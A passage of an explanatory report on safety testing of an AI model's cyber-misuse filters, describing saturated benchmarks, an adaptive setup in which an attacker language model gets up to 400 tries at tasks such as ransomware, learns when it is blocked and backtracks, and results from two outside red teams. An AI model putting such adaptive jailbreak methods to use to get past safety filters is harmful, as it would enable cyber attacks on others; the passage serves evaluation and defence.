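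At the other extreme, Fable 5.1's filters reached the top of the scale on a test of whether they recognise harmful cyber requests. The test can still detect regressions in future versions, but it cannot measure further improvement.

For adaptive testing, Anthropic has a language model attack the protected model on cyber tasks such as ransomware. The attacker can make up to 400 calls, is told when the filters block it and can return to an earlier point to try something else. An automatic check determines whether the attack succeeded. Before testing Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven and changed the model that checks for cheating. It then reran the whole test on three older models, which made their results comparable with those for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

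Two outside red teams also tested Fable 5.1, using the same tasks that Anthropic had reported for Fable 5 and Opus 5. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from the model alone. The other team, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Reusing the tasks but letting attackers write new prompts keeps results somewhat comparable across rounds without relying on old jailbreaks, although the attackers' skill and effort may still vary.

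These tests covered only cyber attacks, which may be why they show no sign of the weakening that Franco found across ten categories of harm.
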